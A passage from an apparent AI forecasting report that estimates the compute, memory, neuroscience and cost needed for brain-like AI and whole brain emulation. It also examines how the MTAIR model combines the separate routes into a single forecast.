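This is a good argument that a learning algorithm with these abilities exists, but weaker evidence that people could find it soon. The genome's 750 megabytes are tiny compared with the information needed to list every synapse, but even a program a hundredth the size of the genome could be very hard to reinvent.

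### Could one gaming computer run it?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he estimated what a human-level system would need to run, where "human-level" means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He started from Carlsmith's formula but chose lower inputs:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

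He rejected the figure of 10^15 synapses because it seems to be based on the assumption that every neuron has as many as the large cells of the cortex. He chose one FLOP per spike partly because, on one account of what dendrites do, a synapse contributes to little more than simple "and" and "or" operations.

Byrnes considers 10^14 FLOP/s a conservative upper limit, because engineers who understood the algorithm wouldn't have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guesses that understanding the algorithm might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but gives no derivation. He later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A program that reproduced the console perfectly struggled on a 3-gigahertz computer, while programs that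 only aimed to run the games well had worked on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that one computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough for human-level intelligence at human speed. The card, the best for gaming when he was writing, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. His estimate assumes that people have known how to build such a system for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

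Memory is the weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes guessed that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model also has. He also guessed that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes and holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. That gives one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten for all of it. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could not hold that much, but one B200 could. Byrnes kept his 75% because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

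One commenter objected that graphics cards reach their rated speed only when they multiply full blocks of numbers. Each neuron in the cortex connects to only a few of its neighbours, so most of the numbers in a block would be zeros. Counting the zeros and updating everything 100 times a second raises the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s. A single card would also have to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second from memory but can fetch only 10^12, so the job would take about 100 cards.

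Byrnes doubts that the brain's sprawling layout saves computation in a way that software would have to copy. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP. A tenth of the cortex, working at his upper estimate of its speed for the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, performs ten times as much. The commenter replied that GPT-3's figure should be closer to 8 × 10^11 and that the brain's could be as low as 3 × 10^11, which would make GPT-3's the larger of the two. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because nobody knows how many passes through GPT-3 equal a thought.

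Jacob Cannell, who also forecasts AI from comparisons with the brain, thinks that training would take around 1,000 graphics cards because of memory. Whether it takes one card or 1,000 hardly affects when these routes could reach human-level AI, because Colossus alone has 200,000 AI chips. But the number is very important for regulation, since governments can track large data centres much more easily than gaming computers.

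### How much training would it need?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes extends the claim to training. He expects the next kind of AI to need at least 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022. For GPT-4, his example, a thousandth of the training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s at peak speed would take 23 days to do this, close to the couple of weeks he expects. He also says that a single gaming card might take many months, but at the speed he quotes for the RTX 4090, it would take more than seven years. Training on one card would be practical only if the algorithm needed much less compute.

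All of this depends on a machine learning about as efficiently as a child. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, extrapolated from language models and put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. If a system that ran at 10^14 FLOP/s had a ratio of 300 million, training it would take

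10^14 × (3.2 × 10^7) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 10^30 FLOP

This is five times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, so hardware would be a barrier again. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference between the two ratios. One suggestion is that a brain of our size could benefit from millions of years of learning, but people die long before that. He thinks this is at most part of the answer, and that the main reason is that the brain uses a different algorithm.

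### What else might a copied cortex lack?

A newborn's brain may have more useful structure than Byrnes allows. He accepts that evolution tuned the brain's architecture and settings, but he thinks a small team could find good enough values by trial and error. If he is wrong, researchers could write down the correct learning rule and still get a poor learner. They would then have to search for the missing structure, and the lifetime anchor's multiplier is meant to account for the compute that search would take.

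A cortex also needs rewards, such as pleasure in food or company. In Byrnes's account, older parts of the brain, including the brainstem and hypothalamus, supply them. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes says that human kindness and the desire to impress people ultimately come from this reward system, and that he has spent years trying to work out how. He worries mainly about safety, because a system with the wrong rewards could be very capable and completely ruthless. But rewards also affect ability. A child who wasn't curious and didn't care about other people would learn much less from the same 18 years, so engineers may have to copy some of the drives as well as the cortex.

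The other obvious objection is that nobody has found the algorithm yet, even though companies have spent so much on AI. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies seldom lie undiscovered for long, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has had a $1 million prize for years, and its proof could still turn out to be short. These examples show only that a simple idea can take a long time to find. Most of the recent money went into language models, so it means little that this spending hasn't produced a brain-like algorithm. But neuroscientists have studied the brain directly for much longer, and they haven't found one either.

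Byrnes expects the new kind of AI "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025. He expects almost no warning, because he thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. A long reply to his essay argues that weaker versions would come first. The basic design of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet developers needed years to turn that design into today's systems. Developers could also combine an unfinished brain-like algorithm with language models and run it on a huge cluster. If the early version were 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, a childhood's worth of learning would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training used. It seems more likely that weaker versions would come first, because companies already own the clusters and would have strong reasons to use them.

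In the interview, Byrnes said he would probably have been surprised by how capable language models had become. He still expected them to struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. This is some evidence against his expectation, but playing a short game is very different from founding a company, which is one of the things he says language models will never do unaided.

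### What can neuromorphic chips do?

On an ordinary AI chip, the processor fetches a network's weights from memory in large blocks and multiplies them by their inputs, even when most of the inputs are zero. A neuromorphic chip stores each group of artificial neurons next to the memory for its connections. It uses event-driven computing, which means that a neuron sends a message only when it fires, and only the neurons that receive the message compute anything.

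Two fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons each have about 4.2 million connections between them. If engineers remove nine-tenths of the connections and only a tenth of the neurons fire at a given step, the chip has to process only about 42,000 connections at that step, or 1% of the original number.

Intel announced Hala Point, then the largest neuromorphic system, in 2024. It is about the size of a microwave oven, draws at most 2,600 watts, and has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel compares the number of neurons to that of an owl's brain. But it has only about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has at least 1,000. About 800 of these machines would hold 10^14 synapses. Together they would draw about 2 megawatts, a tiny fraction of what Colossus 2 uses, so a project could power a system with as many synapses as a brain.

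Its advantage over ordinary chips is less clear. Intel reports more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on a conventional neural network, compared with a peak of about 3 trillion for an H100. However, the test network processed random noise, and Intel had removed nine-tenths of its connections. The result also seems to include skipped operations, because the claimed total of 20 quadrillion per second is about 50 times the number of synaptic operations Intel says the machine can perform. Skipping operations is a real saving if the network still does its job, but a test on random noise can't show whether it does.

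Intel also claims that systems with its neuromorphic chips can use 100 times less energy and run up to 50 times faster than conventional ones, a claim based on small workloads such as processing video and sound as they arrive. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* likewise says that the advantages so far have been "at a smaller scale". Intel calls Hala Point a research prototype and describes language models that keep learning on such chips as only a future possibility.

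Newer machines have done little to change this. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) reports that Darwin Monkey, built by Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab, simulates billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) describes a chip that computes inside its own memory. The claimed speedup is for modelling brain structures and is relative to Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020.

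Spiking neurons can run on ordinary chips, and Intel tested its neuromorphic system, Hala Point, with a conventional network. Better neuromorphic hardware could make a brain-like system cheaper to run, but researchers would still have to work out the missing algorithm, which includes how to connect the neurons and how they should learn.

### Would neuromorphic AI come before emulation?

The MTAIR team's main question about neuromorphic software is whether researchers would reach it on the way to whole brain emulation. Both require neuroscientists to learn what the brain's small parts do, and the team assumed that both need the same scanning technology. Once that technology arrives, researchers will still need time to study the brain in enough detail for emulation. If neuromorphic AI is on the way to emulation, it needs less of that knowledge and would come during that time. For example, if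 scanners are ready in 2045 and emulation needs ten more years of neuroscience, the knowledge for neuromorphic AI would arrive between 2045 and 2055.

The answer depends on how well the brain's design tolerates changes. If its parts are so intricate and interdependent that almost any large change makes it less capable, engineers can't arrange realistic neurons in a new way and would have to copy the whole arrangement, which is emulation. The team thought such a fragile design less likely if small improvements in intelligence are easy to achieve near the human level, and gave particular weight to evidence from the human brain. If Byrnes is right that the cortex repeats one general-purpose unit, engineers could probably change the number and arrangement of units without ruining the result.

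### Training on recordings of the brain

Another commenter on the MTAIR model suggested a method between these routes, which the writer Gwern calls "brain imitation learning". Researchers record people's brain activity with implants or scalp electrodes and train a neural network to predict the recordings, much as a language model learns to predict text. They then train the same network on useful tasks, hoping that it has learned some of the brain's methods.

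The commenter compared this to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Distillation often takes far less computation than training the small network from scratch and gives better results. If a project spends billions of dollars on compute, even a 10% saving would be worth hundreds of millions.

But in distillation, developers can give the large network any input and read its exact output. A scalp electrode picks up the blurred activity of huge numbers of neurons, and an implant records only a small sample of them. A network could learn to predict such signals well without learning how the brain solves problems. The MTAIR team placed the idea under its catch-all for other methods and admitted that its model handles in-between approaches poorly. Much better recordings would make the method more promising and also provide some of the neuroscience that emulation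 needs.

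## What hardware and neuroscience would whole brain emulation need?

Whole brain emulation copies a working brain, so researchers wouldn't have to find the brain's algorithm. They would need to know how neurons and synapses behave and connect, but they wouldn't need a theory of how these produce thought. They would, however, have to measure a brain in far more detail than anyone can today.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* draw the same distinction between emulation and simulation. A simulation matches what a system does by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation of the writer. If you asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An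 emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory, or you would find that it was missing.

To build an emulation, researchers must map the brain's structure, learn how its parts behave, and run the resulting model with a body and surroundings. In the MTAIR model, running the emulation sets the hardware requirement, while the map and the knowledge of how the parts behave make up most of the software requirement.

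### How much detail is enough?

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so the hardware estimates cover a huge range. Those of Sandberg and Bostrom for a human brain run from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. Each level of detail gives the computer more to keep track of:

- The simplest spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, has a single changing quantity, its voltage. Inputs push the voltage up, it leaks back down, and the neuron fires if it crosses a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, or about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons.
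- A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron adds the flow of ions, which brings the total to about 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Dividing each neuron into compartments lets its branches process their inputs separately. With five compartments, the neurons need about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Below that are the chemical reactions inside the cell, which control much of how synapses change during learning.
- At the level of individual atoms, even specialised supercomputers can simulate only a few microseconds in a tiny piece of a cell, so an emulation of a single neuron is out of reach.

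Participants in the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap mostly expected a network of spiking neurons to be enough, perhaps with some of the chemistry added.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* works out two scenarios. The simple one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more complex one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and its synapses also get temporarily weaker or stronger with repeated use, as real ones do. In either scenario, a single modern AI chip could run the brain of a *C. elegans* worm or a fruit fly.

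Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, gives figures for larger brains in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. These figures assume very simple neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | FLOP/s | Memory | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | | | 1 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | | | 1 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 5–10 × 10^15 | 1–2 terabytes | 20 |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^19 | 1,000–3,000 terabytes | 20,000 |

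The 2025 report also gives a much lower figure for the mouse, around 10^14 FLOP/s. At the report's 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, 70 million neurons alone would need roughly that much, so the higher figure probably includes the synapses.

### Updating every synapse, or only the active ones

Most simulators advance in small time steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, and update every neuron and synapse at each one. That is 10,000 updates per second. Suppose that a brain has 1.7 × 10^14 synapses and that each update takes 8 FLOP:

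1.7 × 10^14 × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Nearly all of this work is wasted. If a synapse receives one spike per second, nothing arrives in 9,999 of its 10,000 steps.

An event-driven simulator, like a neuromorphic chip, does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Between spikes, the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the program can calculate in one go how far it has decayed. This makes each update more complicated, say 100 FLOP instead of 8, but the program does it only once per second:

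1.7 × 10^14 × 1 × 100 ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The synapses now need 800 times less computation, but the total for the whole brain falls only about 40-fold, from 1.4 × 10^19 to about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The voltage of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron changes continuously, so the computer still has to update it at every step. At 4 million FLOP/s each, 86 billion such neurons need 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* claims a saving of "several orders of magnitude" for this scenario, an estimate that seems too optimistic. It also says that the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, and that software for AI chips mostly lacks event-driven functions.

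### Why memory runs out before FLOP/s

Besides doing arithmetic, a chip has to store the state of every synapse and fetch it when needed. If each synapse takes 16 bytes, enough for four ordinary 32-bit numbers, a human brain's synapses fill about 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes).

An H100 stores 80 gigabytes and reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. For the irregular arithmetic of a brain model, 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s is more realistic than its headline speed of 10^15. These figures give the number of H100s needed to run one human brain at normal speed:

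| Task | Every synapse at every step | Synapses only on spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Reading the synapses | 8 million | 800 |
| Storing the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |

With an update at every step, the chips have to read all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. A cluster the size of Colossus has roughly enough processing power for the arithmetic, as the 2025 report suggests, but reading the data fast enough would take 40 times as many chips.

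An event-driven program reads far less data, so 8,000 chips could keep up even if fetching scattered values slowed them tenfold. Storage would then be the limit, and most of the arithmetic units in the 34,000 chips would sit idle.

This imbalance has been getting worse. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that amounts to about a 240-fold increase for processing, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for the links.

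The links between chips matter because the chips have to exchange spikes before they can start the next step. In real time, each step lasts 100 microseconds. With 34,000 H100s, each chip simulates about 2.5 million neurons, and updating them takes around 15 microseconds. So even if spikes travelled between chips instantly, this cluster couldn't run a brain more than about seven times faster than real time. Adding chips would make the updates faster, but more chips would then have to exchange spikes in less time.

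### What the 14,000-chip simulation showed

In 2024 Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in China, simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 AI chips. This is the closest anyone has come to running a model of a whole human brain. According to Schons, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, so it took roughly ten hours. It was slow mainly because the chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

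The experiment showed that existing hardware can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. But the team gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They also had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual neurons. A network wired by guesswork can't contain anyone's skills or memories, and by the definitions above it isn't an emulation of a particular brain.

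### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses that connect them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one image to the next.

Even a low error rate makes long nerve fibres hard to trace. With slices 20 nanometres thick, a fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. Software that averages one mistake per 50,000 images has only a 37% chance of following that fibre correctly from end to end. Human proofreaders therefore have to look for places where the software has split one neuron into several pieces or merged different neurons.

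The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals. Researchers have completed connectomes of several worms and of adult fruit flies, but have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest fragment is a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons, of which proofreaders have finished around 2%.

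Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated branches, so $100 is too low a figure for them. Proofreading just the local branches of one difficult mouse neuron takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, while proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. The entire project could take 17 years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that proofreading could cost "upwards of $1 billion". Spread over 70 million neurons, Wellcome's proofreading estimate is $100–300 per neuron, compared with about $14 for a total of $1 billion. The higher estimate looks more realistic for the methods of 2023.

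Those methods are changing quickly. In 2025 Google researchers reported that their system PATHFINDER lets proofreaders work 84 times faster. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the cost of proofreading would fall from $400 to about $5 per neuron, for a total of around $330 million. But so far the result comes from high-quality images, and the paper reporting it had not been peer-reviewed.

Even at $5 per neuron, proofreading a human brain would cost $430 billion. For the total to be $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, which would leave almost no money for people to check neurons.

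Imaging a human brain would also be a huge job. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times as large as a mouse's. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would take four years to scan the mouse brain and over 9,000 years to scan the human one. Finishing the human scan in ten years would take about 19,000 microscopes, and an advanced system costs between $0.5 million and $10 million.

Expansion microscopy could make this much cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and enlarges it, sometimes 20-fold or more, until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Unlike an electron microscope, a light microscope can also show different molecules in different colours. The organisation E11 Bio uses this to label each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins. Software could then use these combinations as barcodes to match a neuron on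 both sides of a damaged slice without tracing it through the gap.

The method is still slow, partly because researchers have used standard microscopes. In the leading demonstration, imaging 0.001 cubic millimetres took 6.5 hours. At that rate, a single microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain, so the method needs much faster optics.

A full set of images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. But researchers can already compress such images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. This would cut the total to about 20 exabytes, which a few large data centres could hold.

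### Recording what the neurons do

A preserved brain shows how the neurons were connected but not how they behaved. To learn how neurons behave, researchers have to record from living animals. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain. Nobody has even managed 90% of the neurons at once, the threshold that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* sets for calling a recording "whole-brain".

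The methods that capture the most neurons are too slow. In calcium imaging, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium flows in, which happens when they fire. They have recorded around 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain this way, about half of the worm's neurons, and a million neurons in the mouse. But the glow rises and fades too slowly to show every spike, and most whole-brain recordings capture only a few images per second.

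Electrodes can detect single spikes, but they damage tissue and usually record from no more than a few thousand neurons. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are also fast enough to detect single spikes, and have worked for tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish. But they are dim, so they need bright light, which harms the cells within minutes.

Schons uses a target of 200 measurements per second for each neuron, or 1.4 × 10^10 per second for a whole mouse brain. The best recordings capture a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 2 × 10^7 measurements per second, 700 times too few. A human brain would need about 860,000 times as many as these recordings provide. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so even the best microscopes can image only to a depth of about a millimetre. Recording activity in a living brain is harder than imaging a dead one, since researchers can cut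 up preserved tissue and take years to image it.

### Why a connectome doesn't determine behaviour

The worm *C. elegans* is the usual example of how a connectome leaves out information that an emulation needs. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of it.

A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how easily each neuron fires. Activity recordings help, but they often fit several explanations. If neuron B usually fires just after neuron A, the synapse between them may be strong, or it may be weak and B unusually excitable, or a third neuron may drive both. To tell these apart, researchers have to activate A by itself and see what B does. They can do this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

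In 2023, Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, slow chemical signals also found in human brains.

Engineers would call this a side channel, a route by which information travels outside the obvious connections. If the brain relies heavily on side channels, every part of the emulation route in the MTAIR model becomes harder. A scan has to record more kinds of molecules, neuroscientists have to learn what each one does, and the computer has to track them all. Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* quotes the 2008 roadmap's view that hardware and neuron models would need only "business-as-usual" development. That view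 applied only if neurons and synapses were the right level of description.

Existing models reproduce small parts of an animal's behaviour. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the fruit fly's connectome and fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The activity spread through the network, with each neuron responding according to its inputs and the strength and type of its connections. This activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. However, the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering, and the model couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

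BAAIWorm, a worm model from the same year, connects its neurons to a simulated body, which crawls towards its target in realistic zigzags. Other researchers trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Those networks are simulations because they learned the patterns in the recordings without reproducing what caused them.

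The larval zebrafish may soon provide a better test. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish and then scanned the same fish's brain. They have published the recordings as a benchmark, in which a model has to predict 30 seconds of activity from the previous 10. They expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Once they have it, they can measure how much the wiring improves the predictions, which nobody has been able to test on a whole vertebrate brain.

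This matters for emulating humans because no one expects to record a whole human brain. Researchers would instead have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, using rules learned from smaller animals. Some evidence suggests this can work. In part of the mouse cortex, for example, a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. But such rules may not carry over from fish to people, and researchers have tested very few of them.

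### Emulations that can learn

Neither scenario in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* includes long-term changes to synapses. An emulation built that way could hold a thought for a few seconds but couldn't form new long-term memories. This would be a serious problem in the MTAIR model, where HLMI has to do most jobs or learn them quickly, because jobs such as running a company require remembering past conversations.

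The rules by which synapses change are probably harder to discover than to compute. Memories form over minutes or hours, so the computer could calculate these changes much less often than it calculates voltages. But imaging a synapse in full detail requires killing the animal, so researchers can't watch the same synapse change over days in that detail. They can study neurons in a dish, but those may not follow the same rules as neurons in a working brain. Sleep, stress and hormones all affect what people remember, so a realistic set of rules may need to include much of the brain's chemistry.

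Small mistakes could also have large effects. Many drugs change people's moods or memories by altering a few chemical processes, and an emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave like a person who is permanently drunk. Such errors might appear only after weeks of simulated life, which would make them slow to find.

### Bodies, laws and public opinion

An emulation also needs senses and a way to act, since people deprived of sensation for long periods don't function normally. Its body can be virtual. Robotics researchers already have fast software for simulating the physics of bodies, and simulating one body takes little computation compared with simulating a brain.

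How accurate the simulated body has to be depends on the purpose. Preserving a particular person might require that person's own hormones and muscles, because movements and moods depend on them. HLMI only requires an able worker, and an emulation might adapt to an inexact body as people adapt to artificial limbs and hearing implants. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, built from data on many individuals.

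The MTAIR team includes a legal and social barrier, so the date of whole brain emulation depends on when society allows it, as well as on when the hardware and software are ready.

This barrier could cause a real delay for several reasons. Present methods destroy the brain they scan, and researchers would probably want brains in excellent condition. Early emulations could be confused or suffering, and turning one off might seem like killing someone. A generic emulation would avoid some questions about identity and consent, but not the question of whether it has experiences. However, a government that saw emulation as a strategic advantage might not wait for the public to become comfortable with it.

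### When could emulation arrive?

Sandberg and Bostrom projected that, if Moore's law continued, computers could run a human-sized spiking network by 2019 and a more detailed electrical model by 2033. They were estimating when the hardware would be powerful enough, not when a working emulation would exist.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combined hardware with the other requirements to estimate when emulation would be possible. Each run of the model drew random values for the level of detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, and progress in scanning and neuroscience, then calculated when all the requirements would be met. Many runs together gave a range of dates. The values for level of detail centred on detailed electrical models, following the roadmap's workshop, and the computing budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion.

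Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes this paper as giving a 50% chance of emulation by 2059, provided that emulation is possible. The chance by 2040 was 10%, and the middle half of the dates ran from 2047 to 2074. An abstract of the same paper gives a "significant chance" before 2064. People sometimes cite that year as the median, but the abstract doesn't call it one, and the year doesn't appear in the 2008 roadmap.

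Hanson's main objection was that the price of computing in the model stops falling permanently around 2040, so an emulation that is too expensive by then remains so forever. The model's budget limit also looks low now, since OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. A larger budget would bring forward the model's dates for emulation only where hardware, rather than neuroscience, was causing the delay.

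Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast:

| Brain | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

Each step depends on the one before it. He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the dates could be 10 years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for humans.

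His cost figures for humans don't fit together well. At current equipment prices, he expects the first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion, more than his estimate for the entire emulation. Both figures can be right only if scanning becomes much cheaper over the next two decades. That could well happen, but because his late-2040s date depends on it, the date is optimistic rather than a midpoint.

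The dates also depend on how many people work on the problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Progress would surely speed up if the field attracted even a tenth of the money that goes into AI data centres, though experiments on animals and tissue are harder to speed up than software development.

### Would it come in time to matter for AI?

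Some people hope that emulation could make the arrival of advanced AI safer, because many emulated copies of a trusted scientist might help check the work of other AI systems. Human emulation would have to arrive before those systems or soon after them. Yet METR and the AI Futures team mostly forecast automated AI research for the early 2030s, more than ten years before Schons's date. The experts in the latest large survey gave a median of 2047 for HLMI, so emulation could arrive at about the same time, but only if it kept to an optimistic schedule.

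Advanced AI could also help build emulations by taking over the proofreading, writing better simulators, and perhaps working out the missing rules from less data. Schons doubts that this would speed up the whole process much, because so much of it is physical. One round of expansion microscopy takes four or five days, and researchers would want to test the method on mice before they destroyed a human brain. If an emulated mouse is supposed to remember something for months, someone has to check that it does. Even with unlimited AI labour, a careful project would probably take more than a year, and other AI systems would keep improving in the meantime.

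The first emulations would also be very expensive workers. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, the 34,000 H100s in the example above would cost $68,000 an hour to emulate one person thinking at normal speed, hundreds of times the cost of hiring a human scientist. All 200,000 chips in Colossus could run about six such emulations.

Simplifying the emulation could make the hardware much cheaper. Many synapses are weak, and leaving out nine-tenths of all synapses would reduce the memory tenfold if the emulation still worked. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, a simplified version might eventually need only a small fraction of the original hardware. But deciding what to leave out requires some understanding of how the brain works, which researchers could also use to build brain-like AI without copying anyone's brain. Emulation seems most likely to matter if the other routes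 stall for decades, or if governments stop work on them long enough for emulation to catch up.

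## How are the separate routes combined into one forecast?

The MTAIR model dates each route by the later of its hardware and software dates, and dates HLMI by the earliest of the seven routes. This would give the right answer if the estimates were exact, but when they are uncertain, the earliest of several estimates tends to be too early and the latest tends to be too late.

### Two opposite biases

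Suppose two routes will both reach HLMI in 2045, and a forecaster's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 years. One estimate might come out at 2038 and the other at 2051, in which case the rule picks 2038. Because the rule always picks the lower number, it favours whichever estimate errs towards being early. On average, the forecast is too early by

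10 / √π ≈ 5.6 years

The MTAIR team calls this an optimizer's curse, meaning that someone who picks the option that looks best tends to pick one they have overestimated.

Within a single route, the bias is in the opposite direction. If the hardware and software will both be ready in 2045, and the estimates have the same errors as before, the later estimate is on average 5.6 years too late.

The team pointed out both biases but corrected for neither, and was unsure which was larger. Which is larger depends on how many estimates are combined at each step. Suppose there are two routes with two requirements each, and all the requirements will actually be met in the same year. The biases then nearly cancel, and the forecast is about one year too late. With seven such routes, it is about five years too early.

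These examples exaggerate the bias because they assume that all the routes arrive at the same time. If the second route really arrives ten years after the first, the bias from picking the earlier estimate falls from 5.6 years to 2 years. With a gap of 30 years, it falls to about a month. So if deep learning is far ahead of the other routes, they hardly affect the forecast.

### Errors that the routes share

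The errors are not independent, because the routes share many inputs. The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s affects the hardware requirement of nearly every route, and all the routes use the same projection of chip prices and budgets. The software or data requirements of most routes depend on how easily intelligence improves near the human level. Simulated evolution and deep learning also share the hard paths hypothesis, while neuromorphic AI and emulation depend on the same scanners being developed.

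If the two errors in the example have a correlation of r, the average bias becomes 10 × √((1 − r) / π) years. The bias shrinks as the correlation rises, but the routes also become worse insurance against one another:

| Correlation between the errors | Average bias of the earlier estimate | Chance that both estimates are at least 10 years too early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 years | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 years | 6% |
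| 1 | 0 | 16% |

If deep learning stalls because intelligence is hard to improve near the human level, the same difficulty will probably hold back hybrids and brain-like algorithms. Someone who treats the routes as independent will therefore be too confident that if one fails, another will arrive on time.

A simulation needs no special correction for inputs the routes share. Each run draws one value for the brain's FLOP/s and uses it for every route, so a high draw delays all the routes that are waiting for hardware. But the simulation can't account for a mistake that isn't one of its inputs, such as the team's general optimism about software.

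Progress on one route can also speed up another. Language models already help hybrid systems translate problems into symbols, and better AI could trace neurons for emulation. The MTAIR model has no general way to represent these effects. The omission has a limited effect on the forecast date of HLMI, because the route that speeds up the others most is usually the furthest along, and its help mainly affects which route comes second.

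### Methods nobody has proposed yet

The catch-all route needs estimates of how often researchers propose a new method and how likely each new method is to reach HLMI in a given year. The team counted past methods and estimated about a 9% chance of a new one each year, which implies about a 62% chance of at least one within ten years.

The team expected other ways of counting to change the figure by no more than a factor of two. It also doubted its assumption that a new method is equally likely to appear every year. Neural networks and simulated evolution date from the 1950s or earlier, so counting only methods proposed after AI research began would give a lower rate.

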